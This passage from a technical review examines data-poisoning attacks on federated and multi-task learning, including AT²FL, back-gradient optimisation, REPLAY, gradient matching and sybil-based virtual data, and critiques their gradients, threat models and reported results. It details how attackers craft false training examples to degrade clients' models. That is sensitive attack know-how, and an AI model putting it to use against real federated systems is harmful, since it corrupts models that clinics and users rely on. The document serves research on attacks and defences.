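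Sun, Cong and colleagues (2021) published a journal version under the same title in the *IEEE Internet of Things Journal*. Its abstract describes the same bilevel program and use of implicit gradients, but puts more weight on networks of connected devices. The abstract does not mention a correction to the gradient.

### Two clients and one false example

A case with a single feature shows how much the approximations matter. Client 1 is the target and has one clean example with feature 1 and label 1. Client 2 is the source, and its only example is a false one with feature $\hat x$ and label 1. Set $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$ and let the coupling penalty be $(w_1-w_2)^2$. Training then minimises

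$$(w_1-1)^2 + (\hat x\,w_2-1)^2 + (w_1-w_2)^2 + w_1^2 + w_2^2 .$$

Setting both slopes to zero gives $w_2 = (3\hat x+1)/(3\hat x^2+5)$ and $w_1 = (1+w_2)/3$. Here $\Omega(1,2) = -1$ and $M(1,2) = 1/3$. The derivative of the target's weight with respect to $\hat x$ can be computed exactly, or with the dual variables held fixed:

| $\hat x$ | Target's weight $w_1$ | Exact derivative | Derivative with fixed dual variables |
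|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.471 | −0.038 | 0.059 |

At $\hat x = 2$, the approximation has the wrong sign. The second column shows that raising $\hat x$ from 0 to 1 increases the weights, but beyond 1 a smaller weight is enough to fit the false example, so the example raises the weights less. The approximation misses this change because it keeps the dual variable fixed.

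The attacker wants $w_1$ as far as possible from 1, the value that fits the target's data. Suppose $\hat x$ must stay between −3 and 3 and starts at 2, where the target's loss is 0.28. Following the exact derivative moves $\hat x$ up to 3, where the loss is 0.32. Holding the dual variables fixed moves it down to −3 instead, where the loss is 0.56. The best choice is $\hat x = -5/3$, with a loss of 0.59. The inaccurate gradient happens to do much better here because the exact one leads to a poor local maximum. Using $\Omega(1,2)$ in place of $M(1,2)$ would send $\hat x$ back up to 3. If the attacker waited for training to finish and then used $\Delta\hat\alpha$, $\hat x$ would not move.

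A flawed gradient therefore doesn't prove that the attack is weak, and Sun and colleagues' experiments are still evidence of how much harm their false examples did. But the flaw undermines the description of the attack as "optimal". They claim convergence to a local optimum because their error curves level off, but such curves also level off when the gradient formula goes to zero for some other reason.

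### What the attacker must know

To compute the attack step, a source client needs the target's clean examples and current weights, and the entry $\Omega(t,s)$. In a direct attack, the attacker could conceivably have this information, since someone who can plant data on a phone may also be able to read the data and the model stored there. In an indirect attack, the attacker needs the same information but by definition has no access to the targets.

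An attacker would not get this information from the protocol. In MOCHA, a client needs only its own weights and its own diagonal block of $M$ to train. Liu and colleagues' server likewise sends each client its own weights and a single diagonal entry. The off-diagonal entries that link a source to a target never have to leave the server. Sun and colleagues do not explain how the attacker would learn these entries, and they do not test an attacker that has to guess them, apart from a baseline that injects random examples and needs no knowledge. Their attack therefore assumes full knowledge, and it is unusually demanding because it requires the targets' raw data as well as what the targets send.

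The timing of the attack is also not quite clear. In the attack as written, the attacker adjusts the false examples between rounds of live training, and so must track the targets' weights as they change. The attacker could instead simulate all of training beforehand and plant the finished examples, but that would require every client's data. In a master's thesis at the University of Zurich, Wang applies AT²FL to a version of federated multi-task learning without a server and classifies it as model poisoning rather than data poisoning. Wang also notes that the field still lacks threat models designed for such systems.

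The server combines the clients' vectors by a weighted sum, $w_t = c\sum_s M(t,s)\,v_s$, without a robust aggregation rule, so the attacker has no defence to overcome. MOCHA tolerates clients that answer late or drop out for a while, but this doesn't protect against a client that answers on time with a vector computed from false data. By the argument of Blanchard and colleagues, a client free to send any $v_s$ could push $w_t$ to any value in that round, provided that $M(t,s)$ is not zero. Only the restriction to data poisoning limits the attacker. Under the hinge loss, each dual variable is at most 1 in size, and each false example has length at most $r$, so $\hat n_s$ false examples on one client can shift $v_s$ by at most $\hat n_s r$.

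Adding a robust aggregation rule would not be straightforward. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all assume that honest clients send similar vectors, and so treat outliers as suspect. But multi-task learning is meant for clients whose models should differ, so a rule that discarded unusual vectors would discard the contributions of the unusual patients and phone users for whom Smith and colleagues designed the method.

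## What the multi-task attack achieved on five datasets

Sun and colleagues tested AT²FL on four data collections, one of which provides two prediction problems. Each client represents a clinic, a person or a region and has its own linear model. The tests measure how much worse the targeted clients' models become when the attacker plants false examples on those clients, on other clients or on both.

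### The clients and their data

EndAD is a set of endoscopy pictures from 544 healthy volunteers and 519 people with gastritis, cancer, bleeding, ulcers or other lesions. The task is to tell the 9,769 lesion pictures from the 9,768 healthy ones. Sun and colleagues ran every picture through a pretrained image-recognition network, which reduced it to 128 numbers, and the federated models received only these numbers as input. To simulate six clinics, they divided the lesion pictures by disease and the healthy ones at random. Each clinic has about 3,300 pictures on average.

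Human Activity Recognition is the phone data that Smith and colleagues had used, with 30 people as clients and 561 features per example. The model predicts whether the person is sitting or doing one of five other activities. Landmine consists of 14,820 objects found by radar in 29 regions. Each region is a client, and its model uses nine features to tell mines from harmless clutter.

According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Parkinsons Telemonitoring* (2009), the Parkinson data come from a six-month trial in which a device recorded the voices of 42 people with early-stage Parkinson's disease in their homes. The dataset has 5,875 recordings, between 101 and 168 per patient, with 16 voice measures for each. The models predict the symptom score a clinician would give, either the full score (Parkinson-Total) or only the part that concerns movement (Parkinson-Motor).

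In every test, Sun and colleagues picked half of the clients at random as targets (three clinics in EndAD and 15 people in Human Activity). The attacker had as many source clients as targets, and for indirect attacks the sources came from the other half. Each source received false examples equal to 20% of its clean data. As a baseline, they repeated the direct, indirect and hybrid attacks with random examples.

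The results are averages over ten runs. They are percentages of misclassified examples for the first three datasets and root mean squared errors (RMSE), in points of the symptom score, for the Parkinson data.

| Dataset | No attack | Random direct | Direct | Random indirect | Indirect | Random hybrid | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndAD | 6.9 | 7.7 | 28.6 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 16.2 |
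| Human Activity | 2.6 | 3.3 | 29.4 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 17.8 |
| Landmine | 5.7 | 6.0 | 13.6 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 5.8 | 9.6 |
| Parkinson-Total | 6.3 | 13.7 | 44.9 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 11.1 | 22.0 |
| Parkinson-Motor | 4.1 | 11.5 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 9.4 | 17.0 |

The clean models were not especially good. On Human Activity, even the single global model that Smith and colleagues trained did better than the 2.6% here. Smith and colleagues chose penalty strengths by cross-validation from seven values between 0.00001 and 10, whereas Sun and colleagues set both penalties to 0.001 on every dataset. The two groups may also have used different training and test sets, since Sun and colleagues do not report how they split the data. It is therefore unclear how a well-tuned system would have fared under the attack.

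### Direct attacks

Direct attacks greatly increased the error on all five datasets. It rose by 22 percentage points on EndAD, 27 on Human Activity and 8 on Landmine, while injecting random examples into the same clients added less than one point on each of these three. Nearly all of the damage to the classifiers therefore came from AT²FL's optimisation of the false examples, which it had initialised at random.

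That doesn't necessarily mean AT²FL found especially harmful directions, because the algorithm can also lengthen an example, up to the limit $r$, and a longer example has more influence on the model. Random examples of length $r$ would have been a stricter baseline, but Sun and colleagues report neither the limit nor the lengths of the random examples.

On the Parkinson data, random injection doubled the error for the total score and nearly tripled it for the motor score. This is probably because under squared loss an example's influence grows with its error, whereas the classifiers' hinge loss would cap that influence. The direct attack added 39 points to the RMSE on Parkinson-Total, of which random examples alone would have added 7.

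*A Comparative Study on Remote Tracking of Parkinson's Disease Progression* (Mohammadi, Hatamlou and Masdari, 2013) lists total scores between 7 and 55, with a standard deviation of about 12. A model that predicted the average score for every patient would therefore have an RMSE of about 12, which is better than the 13.7 after random injection. A model that always predicted whichever end of the range was further from the true score would have an RMSE of at most 37. The direct attack raised the RMSE to 44.9, so some predictions must have fallen outside the range. Limiting predictions to between 7 and 55 would have removed part of the damage.

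*Domain Generalization via Domain-based Covariance Minimization* (2021) trained models on 29 of the patients and tested them on the other 13. One method had an RMSE of 12.2 for the total score and 9.4 for the motor score. So after random direct injection, the targets' own models were less accurate than a model trained only on other patients, though that model was of a different and more flexible kind.

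A given error rate means something different on each of the three classification datasets. EndAD has equal numbers of healthy and lesion pictures, so a model that always made the same prediction would be wrong half the time. The attacked models did considerably better than that. Sitting is one of six activities, so if all six are about equally common, a model that never predicted "sitting" would be wrong about 17% of the time. The attacked models had much higher error rates.

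Only around 5% of the objects in the Landmine dataset are mines, according to *Bayesian Multitask Learning with Latent Hierarchies* (2009), so a model that called everything clutter would have an error of about 5%. The clean models had an error of 5.7%, which rose to 13.6% after the direct attack. Missed mines can account for at most 5 points of that, so most of the errors must be clutter that the model took for mines. We can't tell from the error rate whether the attack also made the models miss more mines, which would be far more dangerous. *Multi-Task Multiple Kernel Relationship Learning* (2016) dealt with the imbalance by measuring the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen mine a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of clutter, but Sun and colleagues did not measure this.

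A direct attack would also harm a client that trained alone on its poisoned data, perhaps just as much. Sun and colleagues did not train separate local models on the poisoned data, so their results do not show whether federated learning made the targets more vulnerable. It might have protected them a little, because the coupling pulls a poisoned model towards the models trained on clean data.

On each dataset, the hybrid attack increased the error by between 41% and 57% of the direct attack's increase. This is roughly what one would expect if the direct and indirect routes did not interact. The sources are drawn at random from all clients, so on average half of the targets receive false data. If those targets had the error of a direct attack and the rest had the error of an indirect attack, the average error would be 18.0% on EndAD, 16.4% on Human Activity and 10.5% on Landmine. The measured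 errors were 16.2%, 17.8% and 9.6%.

### Indirect attacks and the relationship matrix

The indirect attack is the only one that depends on federated learning, and it is by far the weakest. The last column of the table below divides the rise in error by its standard error, calculated from the standard errors that Sun and colleagues report, assuming the clean and attacked runs were independent.

| Dataset | Rise under indirect attack | Relative rise | Rise in standard errors |
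|---|---|---|---|
| EndAD | 0.4 percentage points | 6% | 0.5 |
| Human Activity | 0.9 percentage points | 33% | 0.9 |
| Landmine | 1.7 percentage points | 31% | 3.6 |
| Parkinson-Total | 1.5 score points | 23% | 1.6 |
| Parkinson-Motor | 2.7 score points | 66% | 2.1 |

Only the rise on Landmine is clearly too large to be explained by chance variation between runs. Landmine is also the only dataset where the indirect attack clearly beat random examples planted on the same clients. A paired comparison might give firmer results for the other datasets if Sun and colleagues used the same targets in the clean and attacked runs, but they do not report one. The abstract of the journal version describes the models as sensitive to both direct and indirect poisoning. The evidence for sensitivity to direct poisoning is overwhelming, but the evidence for sensitivity to indirect poisoning comes mostly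 from Landmine.

Sun and colleagues attribute the differences to the relationship matrix $\Omega$, which the server uses to couple the clients. In their plot of $\Omega$, the correlations between targets and sources are high for Landmine and low for Parkinson. They are also low for EndAD, where the indirect attack had almost no effect at any dose. Sun and colleagues conclude that an indirect attack works when targets and sources are strongly related.

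The high correlations on Landmine make sense given the terrain the data come from. As *Multi-task learning via robust regularized clustering with non-convex group penalties* (2024) describes, regions 1 to 15 are fairly overgrown and regions 16 to 29 are bare earth or desert, and the models fall into two matching clusters. With half of the regions chosen at random as targets, nearly every target would have several sources on the same kind of ground. A good test of this explanation would have been to choose all targets from the overgrown regions and all sources from the bare ones, because the indirect attack should then be much less effective.

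The Parkinson results fit less well, because the indirect attack raised the motor error by 66%, the largest relative rise of all, even though the correlations are weak. In relative terms, the attack was also no stronger on Landmine than on Human Activity. The claim that the attack works best on Landmine therefore holds only for absolute differences, and only among the three classification datasets, because percentage points and score points have no common scale.

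The amount of data per client may account for some of this, since a client with more examples is less influenced by the others. An EndAD clinic has about 25 pictures for each weight in its model, and Sun and colleagues note that these clinics can learn good classifiers without help. A Parkinson patient has only about nine recordings per weight. Most of the voice measures are also tiny numbers (one common measure of jitter averages 0.006 in the table by Mohammadi and colleagues), which makes the patient's model even easier to influence unless Sun and colleagues rescaled them. Even a small entry in $\Omega$ might then allow a good deal of damage. A Landmine region has about 57 examples per weight, more than twice as many as an EndAD clinic, so the high correlations remain the better explanation there.

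The pictures of $\Omega$ also leave the direction of cause and effect unclear, because the server learns $\Omega$ during training and Sun and colleagues do not say whether the pictures show it before or after the attack. Zhao and colleagues found strong correlations among attacked tasks, which might suggest that false data can make clients look more alike to the server. If so, some of the darkness in the Landmine picture may be a result of the attack. There is also only one picture for the Parkinson data, although the two scores are separate problems and each would have its own $\Omega$.

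A simple, direct test would have been to fix the off-diagonal entries of $\Omega$ at zero. No false example could then affect another client, so the rise in error under an indirect attack should disappear. Running the attack with several values of $\lambda_1$, which sets the strength of the coupling, would have shown how the damage grows as the coupling gets stronger.

### More false data

On EndAD, Human Activity, Landmine and Parkinson-Total, Sun and colleagues also varied the amount of false data from 0 to 40% of each source's clean data. The error generally rose with the amount of false data, and direct attacks always did more harm than indirect ones. On one dataset, apparently EndAD, the error fell slightly once the amount passed 10%, so the 20% used in the main tests was more than the attacker needed there.

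Sun and colleagues offer two reasons for this fall. First, AT²FL maximises the targets' loss on training data, while the reported error is on test data. Second, the test error had already reached its upper bound at a dose of 10%. The first reason is plausible, and it is stronger because loss can also rise without any increase in error. An example with $y\,w^\top x = -1$ is misclassified and has a hinge loss of 2. Lowering this value to $-9$ raises the loss to 10 without causing another error. An attacker who maximises loss can therefore make a few bad predictions worse when it might instead have turned several correct predictions into errors.

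The suggestion of an upper bound is less convincing. No classification error exceeded 30% in the main tests, but nothing in the set-up prevents a higher one. The decline may also be noise, since the direct attack on EndAD has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

### Step size and convergence

Sun and colleagues tried six values of the attacker's step size $\eta$, from 0.01 to 1,000, on the Human Activity and Landmine datasets, and measured the error after 20 iterations. The error rose with the step size and then levelled off, which they take as a sign that AT²FL converges to a local optimum when the step is large enough.

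A simpler explanation is the limit $r$ on the length of a false example. Suppose the gradient has length 1 and $r$ is 10. A step size of 100 moves the example far outside the permitted ball, and the projection brings it back to a point on the surface almost exactly in the direction of the gradient. A step size of 1,000 ends at almost the same point. The error would then stop changing with $\eta$ whether or not the false examples were near a local optimum. The poor results of small steps were also to be expected, because 20 steps of 0.01 move an example by only a fifth of the gradient's length. With more iterations, small steps might have done as well as large ones or better.

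The printed gradient for all false examples on one client is the same vector multiplied by a different number for each example. If the code follows this gradient, a very long step would send every example it moves to one of two opposite points on the surface of the ball. The main tests used $\eta = 100$, so the poisoned clients may have held large numbers of near-identical examples. Anyone who could inspect a client's data would find these easily, but the server could not inspect it.

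The evidence for convergence over time comes from EndAD and Human Activity, for which Sun and colleagues plot the targets' error and the distance of the training objective from its minimum. Both quantities start high and level off after a few iterations. Sun and colleagues attribute the high start to the initial weights, which they compute from the false examples alone. But if the error then falls, the curves mainly show the models recovering as clean data come in. They show that the lower level, the training, settles down. An attack approaching a local maximum of damage should raise the error over time. Confirming that it had reached one would require moving the finished false examples slightly, retraining the models and finding that no small move did more damage.

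### Untested models, defences and rival attacks

The only neural network in these experiments prepared the EndAD pictures and stayed fixed. Federated training changed only the linear models, so the results do not show how well AT²FL would work against networks that the clients train themselves. *A New Look and Convergence Rate of Federated Multi-Task Learning* (2021) describes a multi-task method that could be used for such a test. The method also trains networks, and the paper tests it on the same Human Activity phone data, using a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. Attacking such networks would require a new derivation of AT²FL.

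Sun and colleagues tested no defence either, and the usual guarantees would not apply in their design. Krum's guarantee does not cover an attacker who controls 15 of 30 clients, and a trimmed mean that removed half of the values at each end would have nothing left to average. Half of the clients is also a far larger share than an attacker is likely to control in a big deployment.

A defence designed for multi-task learning might do better against indirect attacks. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) pulls each client's model towards a shared centre, but penalises the distance to the centre instead of its square, so the pull does not grow with distance. In the simplest case, where each client estimates a single average, the method can shift a client's estimate by at most a fixed amount from what its own data suggest. The error bounds for uncorrupted clients hold however corrupt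 the other clients' data are, but they include an extra term proportional to the share of corrupt clients. When that share is one half, the extra term is about as large as the error of a client that trains alone, so the guarantee is modest. The method does not protect against a direct attack, in which the client's own data are false.

Sun and colleagues caption their main results as a comparison with the state of the art, but they compare AT²FL only with the random attacks. They left out PATOM, the obvious rival. PATOM needs all data in one place, but a simulation could have provided that, and the comparison would have shown whether AT²FL loses anything by adapting to distributed data. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, criticises most studies in the field for testing methods in isolation and under inconsistent conditions. Wang later implemented AT²FL alongside six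 other attacks, including simple ones that flip labels or reverse the sign of an update, for clients that classify photographs or locate facial features.

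## Bilevel data poisoning of neural networks in federated learning

AT²FL could compute its gradient from a formula because linear models with convex losses have a single best solution. Neural networks do not, so attacks on them replace the lower-level problem with something simpler. That substitute largely determines what an attack can achieve and how far it can still be called "optimal".

### Why the exact method fails

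The hypergradient formula requires a single trained model for each choice of poisoned data. In a network with a hidden layer of ten neurons, reordering the neurons along with their weights gives a different parameter vector that makes the same predictions, so every solution has more than three million equivalent copies. Networks also have solutions that make different predictions and react differently to false data.

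Flat directions, which make the Hessian non-invertible, arise in a similar way. Many networks use neurons that output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. Doubling all weights into such a neuron and halving those out of it leaves the predictions unchanged, and also the loss unless training penalises large weights.

The Hessian is also too large to invert, since inversion time grows with the cube of the number of parameters. An attacker can avoid storing it by solving the linear system $(\nabla^2_{ww}G)\,v = \nabla_w F$ iteratively, which only requires products of the Hessian with vectors. Each product can be approximated from the difference between gradients at two nearby points. But the formula still assumes that $\nabla_w G$ is zero, and training a network usually stops before then.

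Federated learning makes an exact derivative harder to compute, because the final model results from hundreds of rounds instead of one minimisation. False data change the update in one round, which changes the model that every honest client starts from in the next. The computation would have to trace all these effects through the honest clients' data, in the order the clients used them.

### Optimistic and pessimistic attackers

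When the lower level has several solutions, the bilevel problem is incomplete, because it does not determine which of them the attacker will face. Let $S(x)$ be the set of all models that minimise the training loss for poisoned data $x$. *Hyperparameter Tuning Through Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization* (2024) describes two ways to complete such a problem. In the optimistic version, the attacker assumes that training will return whichever solution does the most damage:

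$$\max_{x}\;\max_{w\in S(x)} F(x,w).$$

In the pessimistic version, the attacker prepares for the solution that does the least:

$$\max_{x}\;\min_{w\in S(x)} F(x,w).$$

*Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) gives an example in which the lower level has two equally good solutions. Without the paper's constraints, the lower level minimises $(w-x)^4-(w-x)^2$ over $w$, and the minima are at $w = x \pm 0.71$. Suppose an attacker can choose $x$ between −0.2 and 0.2 and wants the damage, $w^2$, to be large. An optimistic attacker picks $x=0.2$ and hopes that training reaches $w=0.91$, where the damage is 0.82. If training settles in the other minimum, at $w=-0.51$, the damage is only 0.26. A pessimistic attacker picks $x=0$, which gives damage of 0.5 at either minimum.

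Bilevel theory offers little help with neural networks because their training problem is generally not convex. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) relaxes the common requirement that the lower-level problem be strongly convex, but still requires it to be convex. In practice, attackers usually simulate one training run and measure the damage to the resulting model. This makes the problem well defined, but it fits the poisoned data to that run, and the real run will differ because a federated system samples clients and batches at random.

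### Back-gradient optimisation

In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Luis Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced the lower-level minimisation with a limited number of training steps. The attacker fixes a starting model $w_0$ and simulates $T$ steps of gradient descent,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla_w G(x, w_t).$$

However many minima the loss has, $w_T$ is an ordinary function of $x$, and the attacker can differentiate it by going through the steps backwards:

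1. Train for $T$ steps and keep only the last model, $w_T$. Set $a = \nabla_w F$ at $w_T$ and $b = 0$.
2. Subtract $\eta\,(\nabla^2_{wx}G)^\top a$ from $b$. This accounts for the direct effect of the false example on the current training step.
3. Subtract $\eta\,(\nabla^2_{ww}G)\,a$ from $a$, so that $a$ now measures how the damage depends on the model one step earlier.
4. Undo the training step by adding the gradient back to the model, then return to step 2 until $w_0$ is reached.

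At the end, $b$ is the hypergradient, except for any term that comes from $F$ depending directly on $x$. The attacker moves the false example along this gradient and trains again. Muñoz-González and colleagues optimise one example at a time and keep its label fixed.

A quadratic loss with Hessian $H$ shows how this relates to the exact formula. After $T$ steps, the factor $1/h$ that the inverse Hessian applies in a direction with curvature $h$ becomes

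$$\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^T}{h}.$$

In steep directions this is very close to $1/h$. In a flat direction, where the exact formula divides by zero, it equals $\eta T$, the total distance the model moves in $T$ steps under a constant gradient of size one. Stopping early therefore avoids the problem of a singular Hessian, but it underestimates how far longer training would move the model in shallow directions.

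Undoing the training steps saves memory because the attacker need not store every intermediate model, but it introduces error. Training subtracted the gradient at the earlier model, whereas the algorithm adds back the gradient at the later one. On a quadratic loss where each training step shortens the distance to the minimum by 10%, undoing one step recovers 99% of the earlier distance, and undoing 60 steps recovers only 55%. Muñoz-González and colleagues say that gradient descent with a fixed step size can be traced back exactly, but *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the methods that cannot.

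The attack worked well against small models. Among spam filters trained on 100 emails, false examples making up 15% of the training data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% and that of a network with ten hidden neurons to 25%. When logistic regression, a linear classifier, was trained on 1,000 images to recognise the ten handwritten digits, less than 6% false examples almost doubled its error.

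The only test on a larger network was much less successful. Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters, trained to distinguish the digits 1, 5 and 6. Ten false images among 1,000 made no significant difference to its error. In the same setting, ten false images made for logistic regression raised that model's error from 2% to 4.3%, while ten random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. Those images had no effect on the network. The experiment can't show whether networks resist small amounts of poisoned data or the attack failed to find effective false images for them.

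### A federated trial on handwritten digits

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, tried the back-gradient attack on a federated system. It was too slow for the full set of 60,000 digit images, so they drew 6,000 at random and spread them over 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The attacker knew every client's data. The attack took ten days on one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card to produce 240 poisoned images.

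When Fang and colleagues trained a model centrally on the clean and false images together, its error rose from 10% to 16%. They then gave the false images either to one malicious client or to all 20 in random shares. The error rates were as follows:

| Aggregation rule | No attack | All on one client | Spread over 20 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10% | 11% | 15% |
| Krum | 23% | 24% | 25% |
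| Trimmed mean | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| Median | 13% | 13% | 14% |

Their own attack, which alters updates directly, did far more harm and raised the error under Krum to 85% even with partial knowledge.

Under the mean, the attack kept most of the effect it had in central training when the false images were spread over 20 clients. The trial's reputation for showing that optimised data poisoning takes ten days of computing and achieves next to nothing is therefore fair only for the three robust rules. The false images' weight in the mean explains the difference between the columns. Each client holds about 60 clean images. When the false images are spread over 20 clients, they make up a sixth of each of those clients' data and carry about 3.3% of the total weight, close to their 3.8% share in central training. When they are all on one client, they make up 80% of its data, but that client has only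 a hundredth of the total weight, so they carry 0.8%.

The trial also provides little evidence about neural networks, because the model was logistic regression. The lower level of the attacker's bilevel problem was central rather than federated training, and it did not include Krum, the median or the trimmed mean. The results therefore show how well poison made for central training transfers to federated learning.

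### Exact gradients through a whole training run

Later work greatly reduced the computing resources needed to differentiate through training. Engstrom and colleagues introduced REPLAY, an algorithm that saves a few intermediate models and repeats short stretches of training to recover the others. It computes the exact derivative of the final result, and its memory use grows only logarithmically with the number of training steps.

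They used it to poison a network trained centrally on CIFAR10. Changing 1,000 of the 40,000 training images lowered the network's accuracy from 92% to 78%, while the strongest earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point. They measured this on new models trained from different random starting points on reshuffled data, so the effect did not depend on a particular training run.

With standard training, exact gradients were often infinite or useless, so Engstrom and colleagues first made the training smoother, for example by having the network average neighbouring values instead of taking their maximum. A real attacker cannot change the victim's network like this, but the same false images still lowered the accuracy of an ordinary network from 92.8% to 82.6%.

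Optimised data poisoning can therefore work against neural networks, although the 2017 test had seemed to suggest that they were immune. REPLAY would be harder to apply to federated learning because it must repeat the training exactly, and an attacker does not have the honest clients' data or know the order in which they use it. The attacker could simulate a federation on similar data of its own, but Engstrom and colleagues tested only centralised training.

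### Matching gradients

Another approach needs less computation because it does not predict the outcome of training. The attacker first chooses the gradient it wants a client to send, then searches for data that produce it. This is easy in a linear model with a single output. The squared loss on an example $(x,y)$ has the gradient $2(w^\top x-y)\,x$, which points along $x$ or directly against it. The attacker can therefore choose $x$ to lie in the desired direction and $y$ to set the gradient's sign and length.

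In a neural network, the gradient depends on the image in a much more complicated way, and there may be no image that produces the gradient the attacker wants. A CIFAR10 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the number of parameters in most networks.

In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024), the attacker computes new false images at every training step. It knows the current model and the aggregation rule but not the honest data, so it uses similar data of its own instead. It chooses a harmful gradient, such as one that reverses the average gradient, and looks for images whose gradient is as close to it as possible. In some settings, 1% of false images was enough to reduce a network on CIFAR10 to random guessing.

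Bouaziz and colleagues found that sending a harmful gradient directly is more effective overall, but that false data can do equally severe damage. Their framework covers both central and federated training. But a real federated attacker could not match the gradient at every training step, because clients usually take many steps between broadcasts of the global model.

### Fake clients with virtual data

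*Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a federated attack based on gradient matching. Each malicious client creates several sybils, fake clients that increase its influence, and supplies them with "virtual" data, which are altered copies of its own images. The targeted attack aims to make the shared model read 1s as 7s and classify everything else correctly.

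The attacker starts with $P$ images that really show a 7 and adds a perturbation $\delta_i$ to each. The labels stay the same. The bilevel problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N_1} \ell\bigl(f_{w(\delta)}(x_i),\,y^{\mathrm{adv}}\bigr) + \sum_{i=1}^{N_2} \ell\bigl(f_{w(\delta)}(x_i),\,y_i\bigr)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad w(\delta)\in\arg\min_w\; \frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}\ell\bigl(f_w(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\bigr),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

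$f_w(x)$ is the model's prediction and $\ell$ is the loss. The first sum runs over images of 1s, which the attacker wants the model to label $y^{\mathrm{adv}}=7$, and the second over images of other classes with their true labels. The upper level is a minimisation because it measures the loss against the labels the attacker wants. The lower level trains the model only on the perturbed 7s. It leaves out the honest clients and the aggregation rule, so even an exact solution would describe a fake client training alone, not the shared model.

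Zhu and colleagues then drop the lower level as well. If the gradients of the two objectives point the same way, they argue, a client that trains on the virtual data will also reduce the attacker's loss. They measure the agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The attacker's gradient comes from a target model $w^{\mathrm{tar}}$, which already makes the desired mistakes. Going from the current global model $w_t$ to the target means moving against $w_t - w^{\mathrm{tar}}$, so this difference stands in for the gradient. The attacker minimises

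$$1-\cos\Bigl(w_t-w^{\mathrm{tar}},\;\; \sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_w \ell\bigl(f_{w_t}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\bigr)\Bigr)$$

over $\delta$ by 300 steps of gradient descent. The fake clients train normally on the resulting images and send their updates to the server.

**The target model.** Zhu and colleagues propose three ways to obtain it:

- **Local and online.** In each round, a malicious client relabels its own 1s as 7s and trains the current global model on the result. Under non-IID data, it may have no 1s to relabel.
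- **Global and online.** The malicious clients all do this, and the attacker averages their models. This solves the problem of missing classes but requires communication in every round. They used it for two sets of small grey images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothing of Fashion-MNIST.
- **Offline.** The malicious clients run a small federation of their own on relabelled data before the real training begins, and keep the final model as a fixed target. They used this for CIFAR10.

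The tests used 50 real clients, 20 of them malicious, and each malicious client created five fake ones. All clients took part in every round, and the attack ran during the last 50 rounds. The two baselines, "feature collision" and the "local method", adapt attacks on central training. The local method matches gradients but considers only the 1s when choosing the target direction.

On the most uneven data, the new attack made the final model assign the attacker's label to 92.4% of target images on MNIST, 80.4% on Fashion-MNIST and 63.7% on CIFAR10. The local method reached about 93% on Fashion-MNIST and 98% on CIFAR10, but it also lowered accuracy on the other classes. Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy on those classes was higher with their attack, by 7.6%, 9.03% and 17.3% for the three datasets. Their claim that the new attack is better on both measures in every case is therefore wrong,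 but the new attack does seem the better choice for an attacker who wants to go unnoticed.

The size of the networks may help explain the weaker result on CIFAR10. Each malicious client perturbs 32 images. On MNIST, that gives it 25,088 adjustable pixels for a network of about 25,900 parameters, so a close match is conceivable. On CIFAR10, it has 98,304 adjustable pixel values for ResNet18, which has around 11 million parameters. The offline target may also have contributed, because a network trained separately can end up in a different minimum, and the models along the straight line towards it need not be good.

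Replacing the bilevel problem with gradient matching removes the need for a Hessian inverse or a long simulation, but the match holds only at $w_t$. Each fake client makes five passes over its data, and the gradient may turn away from the target after the first step. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so the objective doesn't control the size of the update. Most importantly, the attacker no longer searches for the most harmful model but tries to imitate a target chosen by simple relabelling, so even a perfect match would only be as effective as that target.

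The threat model also favours the attacker, who controls 100 fake clients against 30 honest ones, and the server uses plain averaging. Zhu and colleagues weight each client by the size of its dataset but do not state how many images a fake client reports. If each reported only its 32 perturbed images, the fake clients together would have about 5% of the weight on MNIST. They also did not limit the size of the perturbations in the tests, although the formulation includes a bound $\varepsilon$.

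It is also unclear why the attacker needs virtual data. Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot interfere with local training, even on the fake clients. This assumption makes sense if the server can verify that clients run the official software. Otherwise, a fake client could send the target model directly.

### Poisoning adaptation at test time

Some systems keep adjusting a model after it is deployed. In test-time adaptation, a client adjusts the model to suit the unlabelled data it receives, such as photographs from a camera with a dirty lens. One common method, Tent, makes the model's predictions more confident by adjusting a small set of parameters that rescale signals inside the network. Another, CoTTA, adjusts more of the network. In a federated version, clients send their adapted models to the server, which combines them.

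Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPoisonTTP*, studied poisoning in this setting. They take the bilevel form from an earlier attack on a single machine, the Distribution Invading Attack. If $B_a$ is the attacker's data and $B_b$ the honest data in the same batch, the problem is

$$\min_{B_a}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in B_b}\, L_{\mathrm{atk}}\bigl(f_{w^*}(x),\,y\bigr) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w^*\in\arg\min_w L_{\mathrm{adapt}}(B_a\cup B_b;\,w).$$

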